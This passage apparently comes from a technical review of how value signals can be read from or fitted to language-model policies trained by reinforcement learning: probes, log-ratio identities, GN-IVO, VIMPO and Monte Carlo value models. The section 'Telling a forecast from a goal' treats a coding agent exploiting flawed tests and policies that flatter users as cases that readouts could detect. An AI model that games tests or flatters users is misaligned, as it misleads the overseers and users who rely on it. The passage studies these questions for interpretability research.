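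Xu and colleagues tested factual recall to try to rule out general damage to the model. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero lowered accuracy by 38.2 points on MATH500, 40.2 on grade-school math and 16.0 on ARC, a set of science questions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3.0 on another.

But factual answers are also much shorter. Suppose the damage gives every token the same small chance of ruining the answer. If MATH500 solutions average 400 tokens, a chance of about 0.18 percent per token would explain the whole drop. The same chance would spoil fewer than 1 in 100 five-token answers, so factual recall would appear unaffected. The drops on grade-school math and ARC would correspond to responses of about 320 and 120 tokens, both plausible lengths. Copying out a long passage would be a better comparison than factual recall, because it needs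 many tokens and little reasoning.

Activation size is another possible explanation. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that a few coordinates dominate a transformer's representations. Each layer rescales the hidden state by its overall size before using it, so deleting one very large entry makes all the others larger. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues tested four known kinds of outlier, and the most damaging lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points. That is good evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but they did not run these controls in layers 3 and 5, where deleting value neurons did the most damage. Layer 3 also seems fragile in general, since deleting the neurons Wanda selected there lowered the score by 27 points.

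The paper describes its experiments as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". It names two open problems: whether probes trained on different rollouts would select the same neurons, and how far those neurons overlap with coordinates that have large activations. Its conclusion is less cautious, saying the interventions "confirm" that value neurons are specifically tied to reward. The paper also thanks Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but does not report the results.

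Some further controls would be easy to run. Replacing each neuron's activity with its average, instead of zero, would remove the information it carries while disturbing the rest of the network less. Removing 36 other coordinates with equally large activations would test whether size alone explains the damage. Researchers could also train the same probe on shuffled rewards. The loss penalizes predictions that jump from token to token, so the probe may favor coordinates that stay steady through a response, whether or not they carry information about success. If removing the coordinates selected with shuffled rewards did as much damage, information about reward would not explain the original result.

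### Neurons that follow changes in value

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that react when a solution starts to go better or worse. They call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal whether a reward is larger or smaller than expected. They split solutions into paragraphs, estimated the value at each break by sampling continuations, and trained a second probe to predict the change across each paragraph. They kept only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3.

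A small share of coordinates again did about as well as all of them. Neuron 1517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step in one solution and dipped when the model made an error in another. The overall relationship is much weaker than in these examples. The rank correlation between predicted and sampled changes, averaged over all layers, was 0.28, and it was lower at the three other cutoffs tested.

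If gains and losses were equally common and the probe predicted only the direction, a correlation of 0.28 would mean the probe was right about 64 percent of the time. The PPO critics that Wang and colleagues tested on a frozen policy were right 50 to 54 percent of the time, but that test included much smaller changes. The probe also had an unusual advantage because its inputs express each neuron's activity relative to that neuron's mean and spread over the whole response. A reading in the third paragraph therefore depends partly on text that the model wrote later.

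Using the probe to choose among four candidates at each paragraph break still raised average accuracy on MATH500 across three models to 72.3 percent, from 66.1 percent with a random choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported similar prediction-error signals inside Llama 3 70B while it solved reinforcement learning problems given in its prompt.

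### POISE: a baseline from the policy's own states

Choi and colleagues use a probe during reinforcement learning itself. Their method, POISE, replaces the critic with a linear regression on numbers that the policy has already computed, which avoids the large groups that GRPO needs for a good baseline. For Qwen3-4B, the inputs are:

- the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the prompt, taken from layer 19;
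- the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the reasoning, from the same layer;
- three averages of the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, which is high when the policy is unsure what to write next.

The probe takes a response as input but is meant to predict the value of the prompt, so its training target is RLOO's baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If the target included the response's own reward, the probe would partly learn to predict that response's reward. With that reward left out, the probe can use the response only as evidence of how well the policy tends to do on such a prompt. RLOO subtracts the noisy average directly, whereas POISE fits a regression to thousands of recent examples and subtracts the prediction.

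The trainer samples two responses per prompt, and the baseline for each is the probe's prediction from the hidden states of the other. Suppose the model answers the jacket question correctly once and wrongly once. The probe predicts 0.45 from the wrong attempt and 0.5 from the correct one. The correct attempt then gets an advantage of $1 - 0.45 = +0.55$, and the wrong one gets $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$.

The swap is necessary because a baseline must not depend on the response it applies to. Let $g(y)$ be the probe's prediction from response $y$, and let $u(y)$ again be the change in weights that makes $y$ more likely. If each response supplied its own baseline, and $g$ stayed fixed during the update, the expected update would be

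$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - g(y))\,u(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[g(y)].$$

The second term trains the policy to lower the probe's prediction. If the probe has learned to associate uncertain text with failure, the term rewards the policy for writing uncertain text. In math training with Qwen3-4B, the version without the swap averaged 40.7 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.1 percent for the full method.

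### How the probe compares with a full critic

Choi and colleagues compared their probe with a critic as large as the policy, across four policies and five datasets covering math, coding, tool use and instruction following. The critic and the probe learned from the same 4,096 examples. The probe's predictions correlated better with observed success rates in 18 of the 20 comparisons and had a smaller average error in 16. On one math dataset with Qwen3-4B, the correlations were 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic.

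The two did not have the same information, because the critic saw only the prompt while the probe also saw a complete attempt. An ablation on Qwen3-4B and math problems shows how much this matters:

| What the probe sees | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Response length | 0.49 |
| Hidden states from the prompt | 0.57 |
| Mean entropy of the response | 0.78 |
| Hidden states from the reasoning | 0.82 |
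| Prompt states, reasoning states and entropy | 0.83 |

Given only the prompt, the probe had a correlation of 0.57, below the critic's 0.68, though the probe's average error was slightly smaller. The results therefore show that seeing one attempt helps a lot in predicting how the next will go, but not that a policy's hidden states predict the value of an unanswered prompt better than a full critic can. The small training set also put the critic at a disadvantage, since it had billions of weights to adjust and the probe had about 5,000.

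A fairer comparison is full training with PPO, where the critic sees every partial response. Across 17 benchmarks, POISE averaged 58.1 percent and PPO 57.2 on Qwen3-4B, and POISE led by 49.9 to 49.3 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Two logic benchmarks account for the whole lead on Qwen3-4B. The probe did about as well as the critic with a small fraction of the compute. Choi and colleagues found that it stayed accurate as the policy changed, but they refit it at every step, so this doesn't show that one fixed probe would stay accurate throughout training.

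POISE also gives one number per response. It doesn't show where in the solution the policy's chances changed.

### Whether the model can tell that its answer is right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these intermediate answers to test whether hidden states encode an answer's correctness. They split each reasoning text into chunks that end in an answer, had another language model mark each answer right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of the chunk. Five of their six models had learned by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

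On new problems from the math dataset they were trained on, the probes had AUCs above 0.7, and the best exceeded 0.9 on AIME. Probes for logic puzzles did worse. The predicted probabilities were usually within about 0.1 of the observed frequencies. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

The probes transferred unevenly to other subjects. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.83 on grade-school math but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles reached just 0.67 on them. The MATH and grade-school probes were both badly calibrated on AIME, with average errors of 0.25 or more. The probes may depend partly on how right and wrong answers look in a particular subject.

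The correctness of an intermediate answer also differs from value. If a model has just written a wrong answer but usually catches that mistake, a correctness probe should give a low number and a value probe a high one.

The models did not make full use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer a high probability of being correct, they used up to 24 percent fewer tokens without losing accuracy. A good probe therefore doesn't prove that the policy uses the same signal to decide what to do next.

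### Difficulty and confidence

A probe can predict success from the difficulty of the problem, without any information about the solution in progress, just as a critic that uses only the prompt can. Zhang and colleagues found that their probe's accuracy rose steeply in the first tenth of a chunk, changed little for a long stretch, and rose again just before the answer. One would expect this pattern if the probe first picked up the difficulty of the problem and later whether the answer looked right.

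Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this shortcut, because a probe that relies only on the prompt has an AUC of 0.5 on such comparisons. The guided search by Xu and colleagues comes close to this test. All four candidates continue the same prefix, so the 6-point gain over random choice suggests their probe captures more than difficulty.

Confidence is harder to separate from value. In the POISE ablation, entropy alone gave a correlation of 0.78, and computing entropy requires only the output probabilities, not the hidden states. Confidence and value differ when a model is confidently wrong. A weak model that always adds 20 percent to the jacket's price and answers 96 has low entropy and almost no chance of success. Testing a readout on problems like this would show whether it follows the success rate or only the model's certainty.

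Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that behaves much like confidence. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, its next paragraph satisfies the rule at a particular token. The value axis is the average hidden state after that token minus the average before it.

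The axis carried over to tasks with no such feedback. On AIME problems, readings were higher when the model called its answer correct, and they dropped just before it backtracked. Adding the direction to the hidden states made the model more likely to predict success and less likely to change course. When Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether the answer was incorrect, adding the direction made "yes" less likely, so the direction doesn't simply promote agreement.

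These interventions are better causal evidence than setting neurons to zero, because they shift behavior in both directions instead of breaking the model. But they change how confidently the model acts, and a model that stops doubting a wrong solution is no more likely to succeed.

### What was there before reinforcement learning

If critic-free training had created these representations, the base model should lack them. Xu and colleagues compared value neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B and two models trained from it, one with GRPO and one with PPO. With 36 neurons selected in each model, the reported overlaps work out as follows.

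| Models compared | Shared value neurons, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Base and GRPO-trained | about 16 |
| Base and PPO-trained | about 16 |
| GRPO-trained and PPO-trained | about 14 |
| Two random selections | fewer than 1 |

Both trained models share slightly more value neurons with the base model than with each other. Training with a critic evidently didn't give the policy a very different set, and most of the overlap between the trained models probably comes from their common origin. Shared neurons don't prove that the models represent value in the same way, however, because coordinates with unusually large activations could also carry over from the base model.

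*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, presented at a 2026 conference, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It trained language models in a maze made of symbols with no good or bad associations, then extracted directions for rewarded and punished paths. On unrelated tasks, the punishment direction led to backtracking, refusals and expressions of uncertainty, and the reward direction had the opposite effects. The directions had the same effects in models that had never trained on the maze. The effects largely remained when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning.

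Later training can still strengthen such a signal. Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker correctness signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in a version fine-tuned on long reasoning. But each model judged its own solutions, so the difference may come partly from the text. Giving both models identical solutions would show what training changed inside the network.

### Telling a forecast from a goal

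Even a perfect probe of success would only forecast success. The labels would be identical whether the probe was fitted to the agreeing policy or the accurate policy from the earlier example, so they would not train it to detect the difference in goals.

The training tasks make this worse because correctness, reward and doing what the user asked nearly always coincide. Researchers could test readouts on cases where they differ:

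| Situation | Is the answer correct? | Does it earn the reward? | Does it do what the user asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves an ordinary math problem | yes | yes | yes |
| The user asks for a wrong answer, and the usual checker grades it | no | no | yes |
| A coding agent exploits a flaw in the tests | no | yes | no |

A readout that stays high when the agent exploits the tests but falls when a user asks for a wrong answer tracks expected reward. A readout with the reverse pattern tracks the user's request, and one that falls in both cases tracks correctness. This comparison works only if the model knows the grading rule well enough to expect these rewards.

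Jiang and colleagues showed that such differences can appear. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word had the highest reading among the options in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent before training. Some of these models were told to use their preferred word in variable names, and they then wrote code with fewer comments, much as they did when the researchers raised the reading directly. Naming a variable "grapefruit" does not make a program more likely to work, so the reading had partly come to follow what training rewarded.

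That still doesn't show that the axis represents a goal. When Jiang and colleagues raised the axis reading on a word in the user's list of options, the model did not choose that word more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is. The experiment is limited evidence, because preference training had not raised the readings on the user's words, so the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place.

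A more direct test would offer the model a choice between an easy problem worth 1 point, which it solves 90 percent of the time, and a hard one worth 10 points, which it solves 30 percent of the time. The model is more likely to succeed on the easy problem, but the hard one has a higher expected reward, 3 points compared with 0.9. The readings for the two options would show whether the model represents its chance of success or its expected reward. Researchers could then raise the reading for one option as the model considers it, without changing the points or the model's skill. If the model only reports more confidence, the readout is a forecast. If it switches to that option across many kinds of reward, the signal helps to steer its choices.

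## Can a value function be computed from the policy's own probabilities?

In theory, if training exactly maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the trained and reference models' probabilities determine how value changes at every token, without a critic or probe. Real training runs rarely meet these conditions, and many GRPO runs leave out the penalty the calculation depends on.

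### The log-ratio identity

Suppose the trainer maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. This divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the responses that the policy writes. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

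It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one.

To get from whole responses to a prefix $s_t$, add up the probabilities of all responses that begin with it. The reference probability of the prefix factors out, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(s_t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\beta} \mid s_t\right]}{Z(x)}.$$

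Now define the soft value of a prefix as $V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta} \mid s_t]$. At the prompt $s_0$ this is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \sum_{k<t} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_0).$$

For a single token, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is $V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$, which equals $Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)$, a soft version of the advantage. The two differences are equal because adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same next state, and the reward comes only at the end.

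If $\beta = 0.05$ and the log-ratios over a prefix sum to 2, the trained model is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the reference model to write that prefix. The soft value has risen by $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ since the prompt.

The soft value equals the optimal policy's expected reward minus the penalties it has yet to incur. It therefore tends to rise over the course of a response, as a critic's predictions do in RLHF.

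### What the number means for a right-or-wrong reward

With a reward of 0 or 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, a success counts $e^{20}$ times as much as a failure in the average that defines the soft value. Failures hardly matter, so

$$V^*(s_t) \approx 1 + \beta \log p_{\text{ref}}(s_t),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(s_t)$ is the reference model's chance of success from that prefix. The summed log-ratio is then the logarithm of the factor by which this chance has grown. A sum of 2 could mean that the reference model's chance rose from 10 to 74 percent.

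The table applies this to the jacket problem, treating the earlier success rates as those of the reference model.

| Prefix ends after | Reference model's chance of success | Summed log-ratio | Soft value | Optimal policy's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the question | 0.4 | 0 | 0.954 | almost 1 |
| line 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.954 | almost 1 |
| line 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.995 | almost 1 |
| line 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.995 | almost 1 |
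| line 4 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |

The log-ratios identify line 2 as the decisive step. But the optimal policy almost never fails, so its ordinary value is flat, and a perfect critic of expected reward would show no change at line 2. The readout describes how much the line would have helped the reference model, whereas a critic predicts how well the current policy will do.

### From preference training to GN-IVO

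*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the token-level identity for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy to give preferred answers higher log-ratios than rejected ones. Both answers start from the same prompt, so the unknown $V^*(s_0)$ cancels.

The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and examined its log-ratios token by token. In one summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This example is encouraging, but they did not measure how often the method works. In 2024, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* extended the idea to reward models for math. It found that a log-ratio trained only on final outcomes also gave useful scores for individual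 steps, and that adding step labels brought no further improvement.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, built a reinforcement learning method on the identity, called GN-IVO. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible response. GN-IVO avoids this by comparing responses within a group. It samples $K$ responses to one prompt from the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, cuts them all at the same random position, and computes

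$$w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t^{(i)} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s_t^{(i)} \mid x)}.$$

Any constant shared by the whole group, including $Z(x)$, cancels in $q_i$. Training minimizes $-\sum_i w_i \log q_i$, which shifts probability toward prefixes whose responses received high rewards.

The paper proves that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the minimum recovers the soft value up to a constant shared by all prefixes of the same length. The proof uses the raw weights $e^{R_i/\beta}$, but the experiments use the normalized weights $w_i$ for stability, so the guarantee applies only approximately to the tested version.

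On five math benchmarks, GN-IVO averaged 35.4 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 32.4 for GRPO and 29.5 for PPO. Most of its lead over GRPO comes from solving four more problems across three small contests. Comparing GN-IVO with a variant that uses only complete responses is a better test of whether comparing prefixes helps. On three writing tasks with two models, the version with prefixes earned more reward than that variant in five of six comparisons.

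### VIMPO

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use the ordinary expected reward instead of the soft value. They assume that at each prefix the policy is the best trade-off between its action values and the penalty for that one token. The identity then gains a term. With $\ell_t$ as the log-ratio of token $a_t$, it reads

$$\beta\,\ell_t - \beta\,\text{KL}(s_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\text{KL}(s_t)$ is the average log-ratio over the next tokens that the policy might choose. Subtracting it removes the upward drift, so the left side averages zero, as an advantage should. Because this value leaves out future penalties, the formula applies to a slightly different ideal policy from the one in the original identity.

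VIMPO takes the group's mean reward $\bar R$ as the value of the prompt and trains the policy to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\beta \sum_t \big(\ell_t - \text{KL}(s_t)\big) - (R - \bar R)\right]^2.$$

It also uses each token's term in the sum as an advantage in a PPO-style update. This update amplifies shifts the policy has already made relative to the reference model, and the reward enters only through the squared loss.

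Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 39.5 percent on four math benchmarks after training with VIMPO and 37.4 percent after training with GRPO. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the rewards at random, the scores after 200 steps were 35.9 percent with VIMPO and 32.2 percent with GRPO. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not compare VIMPO with PPO.

These scores don't show that the implied values are accurate. VIMPO used $\beta = 0.0005$. For a correct response in a group with a mean reward of 0.375, the log-ratios would have to exceed their expected total by $0.625/0.0005 = 1{,}250$ to bring the loss to zero. That is probably far out of reach in a normal run. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, and the gradient of the loss is

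$$-\beta\,(R - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Minimizing the loss therefore begins with Dr. GRPO's update, scaled by $\beta$. While the sum is far from its target, the squared loss can improve the policy much as Dr. GRPO does, whatever the individual log-ratios mean. Kang and colleagues found that training with this loss alone worked, but the policy learned more slowly than with the full method.

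### A value signal in the backward pass

The value-gradient hypothesis, which Asadulaev and colleagues proposed in May 2026, locates value information in the training computation instead of the finished model's probabilities. Its exact form, in which the backward signal equals the rate of change of value on average, requires several conditions:

- The whole rollout, including the reward, is differentiable, so tokens must behave like continuous quantities.
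- The policy's randomness is noise added to its output, with a distribution that does not depend on the weights.
- The update treats the advantages as fixed numbers, and PPO's clipping is inactive.

In real text, the first condition fails whenever the model samples a token. The backward pass can still reach earlier positions through attention, but it leaves out the effect of a hidden state on which token the model chooses. The bound on this error at each token is proportional to $\sqrt{H_t/\log|\mathcal V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. Reducing the entropy by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10, and errors can build up over later tokens. The bound is largest where the model is most uncertain about the next token, which is often where the choice matters.

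The experiments used checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and a task that required copying a label (A, B, C or D). The reward was the probability of the correct label, so it was differentiable. A score based on the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with how much each checkpoint gained from reinforcement learning. The answer is a single token, so the task hardly tests whether the signal assigns credit across a long solution.

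Even if the hypothesis holds for long solutions, it doesn't make the log-ratios of a finished model accurate values.

### Where the readout breaks

With no penalty, $\beta$ is zero, so the identity gives no scale for converting log-ratios into reward. Every policy that always answers correctly is also equally good, so there is no unique optimum. The log-ratios then depend on the learning rate, the length of training and the order of the data. Kang and colleagues turned off the penalty in their GRPO baseline and describe this as common practice for training with verifiable rewards.

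GRPO runs that keep the penalty have a different problem. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where the original algorithm settles if it converges and clipping plays no role. GRPO's estimate of the KL penalty has the right average but the wrong gradient, and dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt. For very large groups, the result is

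$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{1 - \hat A(y)/\beta},$$

where $\hat A(y)$ is the response's GRPO advantage under the final policy. The standard identity would require an exponential here.

The difference is large in practice. With $\beta = 0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as a default in a popular training library, and a reference model that solves the jacket problem 40 percent of the time, the final policy solves it 99.9 percent of the time. The log-ratios of a right and a wrong answer differ by about 7.9, so the identity gives a reward difference of $0.04 \times 7.9 \approx 0.31$, while the true difference is 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty's gradient and dropping the division by the standard deviation together restore the usual form.

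Changing the reference model during training also changes the scale. GN-IVO replaces its reference after every iteration. If each of ten iterations reached its optimum, the policy's log-ratios against the original model would match those from a single run with $\beta/10$. In practice, iterations stop short of the optimum, so the effective $\beta$ is unknown.

Log-ratios also don't determine $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt. They can't show whether the model's expected reward is higher on one math problem than another, the comparison that trained critics handle best. At an exact optimum, the reward of one finished response would be enough to recover $V^*(s_0)$ from the log-ratios. Otherwise, estimating it requires sampling.

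For agents, the sum of log-ratios along a rollout misses part of the change in value. When a test result arrives, the chance of success may jump, but the policy did not write the result, so the result has no log-ratio. *Se-DPO* (2026) points out that even within the policy's own text, log-ratios are noisier where the reference model is uncertain, because a small change in the policy can then have a large effect.

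### What it could reveal about a goal

This readout comes from the policy itself rather than a separate critic. The agreeing policy and the accurate policy from the earlier example had identical critics. But if both started from the same reference model, their log-ratios would differ on the question with the false belief about boiling water, because one policy has become more likely to agree and the other more likely to disagree. However, someone who could ask both models that question would learn as much from their answers.

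More seriously, the calculation produces a reward function for any behavior. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is the optimal policy for some reward. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake because training did not fix it, the calculation treats the mistake as a preference. To separate a preference from a lack of skill, a researcher needs independent evidence that the policy is close to its optimum. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related approach that drops the reference model and treats a model's raw token scores as action values, assuming that the model's training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations.

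The same log-ratios are also compatible with many reward functions. Adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the prefix that is zero at the end, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the log-ratio jumps when a draft begins to flatter the user, training may have rewarded those tokens directly, or the flattery may have made a later reward more likely. If the reward came only at the end, the first explanation is ruled out, but the final score may still have been higher for flattering drafts.

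Comparing the policy with the reference model also misses goals that the reference model already had. If the reference model flattered users and training did not change that tendency, the log-ratios on flattering text would be near zero.

### How to check it

Checking whether the policy is at the optimum requires only scored rollouts and the two models' probabilities. At the optimum, the log-ratios over a whole response sum to $(R - V^*(s_0))/\beta$. All correct responses to the same prompt should therefore have the same total, whatever their length, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the total for a wrong response should be 20 lower. If the totals for correct responses vary widely, the policy is not at the optimum and its log-ratios are not soft values.

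A Monte Carlo check would test individual parts of a response. It could follow Wang and colleagues' test of critics, which compares predicted and sampled changes between points along a response. The continuations should come from the reference model, because its chances of success define the soft value. If the reference model's success rate rises from 10 to 74 percent between two points, the log-ratios between them should add up to about 2. Hard problems require many continuations, since at a success rate of 1 percent, 256 continuations contain only two or three successes on average. Continuations from the trained policy would instead test whether the log-ratios also track that policy's own chance of success.

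The closest existing test measures the effect of single updates. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO and no KL penalty, then recorded which tokens became more or less likely after an update. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage. They propose that when a token appears in both correct and wrong responses, the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel, while tokens more specific to correct responses keep a net upward push.

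They then sampled continuations before and after selected tokens. On average, tokens that had become more likely raised the chance of success more than tokens that had become less likely. This held for tokens from both correct and wrong responses, so changes in probability contain some information about value even without a penalty. But the average gap was small, plotted in thousandths, and it shrank or even reversed when nearly all responses in a batch were right or nearly all were wrong.

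## How can a value model be fitted to a finished policy, and what is it good for?

Anyone who can sample from a finished policy and score its responses can train a value model for it, even if the policy never had a critic. The value model can guide a search for better answers and help researchers choose which parts of a response to sample from. Researchers can train it to predict any reward they can compute, including rewards not used to train the policy, so a good fit doesn't show that the policy pursues that reward.

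### Collecting the labels

The researcher first freezes the policy so that every label describes the same model. The policy then answers a set of prompts. The researcher cuts the responses at various points and lets the policy continue from each cut. The final score of each continuation is a label for the prefix it continues.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted a value model to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They started with 94,000 math problems and kept the roughly 50,000 whose answers a program could check reliably. For each problem, they collected 14 solutions from four models of different sizes, cut each solution at four random points, and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model finish it from each point. This gave 56 labels per problem. The prefixes can come from other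 models, which makes them more varied, but the continuations must all come from the policy under study because the labels measure its chance of success.

They recommend cutting more often near the beginning, where values are harder to predict. But their published formula makes the probability of a cut at token $i$ proportional to $\sqrt{i}$. If $i$ counts from the start of the response, this favors late cuts and puts the average cut 60 percent of the way through.

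Finally, they dropped the 10 percent or so of problems on which all 56 continuations failed, which left 45,000 problems and 2.5 million continuations. That makes sense for search, since a value model can't help much with a problem the policy never solves. A researcher who wants to measure the policy should keep those problems. Otherwise the value model has no examples of them to train on and will probably overestimate the policy's chance of solving similar ones.

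### Sampling error and budget

The simplest label is the outcome of one continuation, 0 or 1. A researcher can also average the outcomes of $K$ continuations from the same prefix. As with a group average, the standard error is $\sqrt{v(1-v)/K}$, where $v$ is the prefix's true value.

| Continuations per prefix | Error at a true value of 0.5 | Error at a true value of 0.9 | Total for 10,000 prefixes |
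|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 10,000 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 90,000 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 320,000 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2,560,000 |

A modest project might use 1,000 prompts, 10 prefixes per prompt and 32 continuations per prefix, for a total of 320,000 continuations. If full responses average 8,000 tokens and the prefixes end at evenly spread points, a continuation averages about 4,000 tokens, and all of them together come to 1.28 billion tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues report speeds of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. At that speed, generating the continuations takes about 71 GPU-hours.

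The same budget would also allow 320,000 different prefixes with one continuation each, which is often better for training because the prefixes are more varied. Under squared error, averaging 32 outcomes at one prefix adds no information, since training on the average with 32 times the weight has the same effect as training on the outcomes separately.

Testing, however, needs many continuations from each prefix, because a single outcome of 1 can't show whether a prediction of 0.6 or 0.8 was closer to the truth. Even 32 are too few for studying small changes. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of up to 0.125, so a real drop from 0.6 to 0.5 would often go unnoticed. A sensible plan is to set aside another 50 prompts for testing and sample 256 continuations from each of their 500 prefixes, which adds 128,000 continuations. Thorough tests can require far more. In the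 TPPO study, Wang and colleagues sampled 5.9 million continuations just to evaluate their critics.

### Training and testing the model

The outcome of a continuation is a valid label for the prefix it started from and for every longer prefix along the way, because the frozen policy wrote every token of the continuation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained on all of these prefixes. Their value model started as a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a small two-layer network in place of the last layer.

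The value model outputs three probabilities: that the final answer will be correct, that it will be wrong, and that the policy will reach its length limit before finishing. The first probability is the value. The third helps explain a low value, which can mean that the policy has made a mistake or that it is running out of tokens. On the contest problems, as many as half of this policy's responses ended at the limit of 16,384 tokens. Training the value model took 24 hours on 128 H100 GPUs, in addition to the computation used to generate the data.

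The test prompts must be new to the value model. If other responses to the same prompt were in the training data, the model could have memorized how hard the prompt is. On new prompts, the researcher can repeat the two tests that PPO critics did badly on, which were picking the best of several next steps and predicting the direction of change.

Another test is calibration. Among prefixes with a predicted value near 0.7, about 70 percent of continuations should succeed. This is the easiest test to pass, because a model that assigns every prefix the policy's success rate on its prompt is perfectly calibrated on the policy's own responses.

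Sampling noise adds $v(1-v)/K$ to the expected squared error of any value model, which makes the model look worse than it is. The researcher can subtract an unbiased estimate of this noise, $\hat v(1-\hat v)/(K-1)$, where $\hat v$ is the sampled average. With 32 continuations the noise is at most 0.008, so a measured error of 0.020 could mean a true error of 0.012.

Noise also distorts any list of the largest changes, because some look large only by chance. Using one set of continuations to find the changes and a fresh set to measure them corrects for this.

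### A fixed target is easier, but not easy

During PPO, a critic predicts the success of a policy that changes with every update. Suppose the policy's success rate on the jacket question rises from 0.4 to 0.8 during training. A critic trained equally on all the rollouts would predict about 0.6, which is too low for the final policy, while one trained only on the latest rollouts would have much less data. Rollouts from a frozen policy don't go out of date, so researchers can keep adding data and train on it several times. Wang, Zhou and colleagues made five passes.

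Freezing the policy is not enough to make a critic accurate, though. When Wang and colleagues trained critics on a frozen policy in the TPPO study, the standard ones still predicted the direction of change only slightly better than chance. Each response still had a single outcome, and neighboring prefixes were nearly indistinguishable to the critic.

Branching from shared prefixes should help with the first problem. If one continuation of a prefix succeeds and another fails, the model can learn that both outcomes were still possible at the end of the prefix. But even with better labels, based on 50 continuations per step, the models that Du and colleagues trained missed most of the decisive steps in correct answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues judged their value model mainly by how much it improved a search, so it is unclear how well it follows individual steps.

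### Using the value model to search

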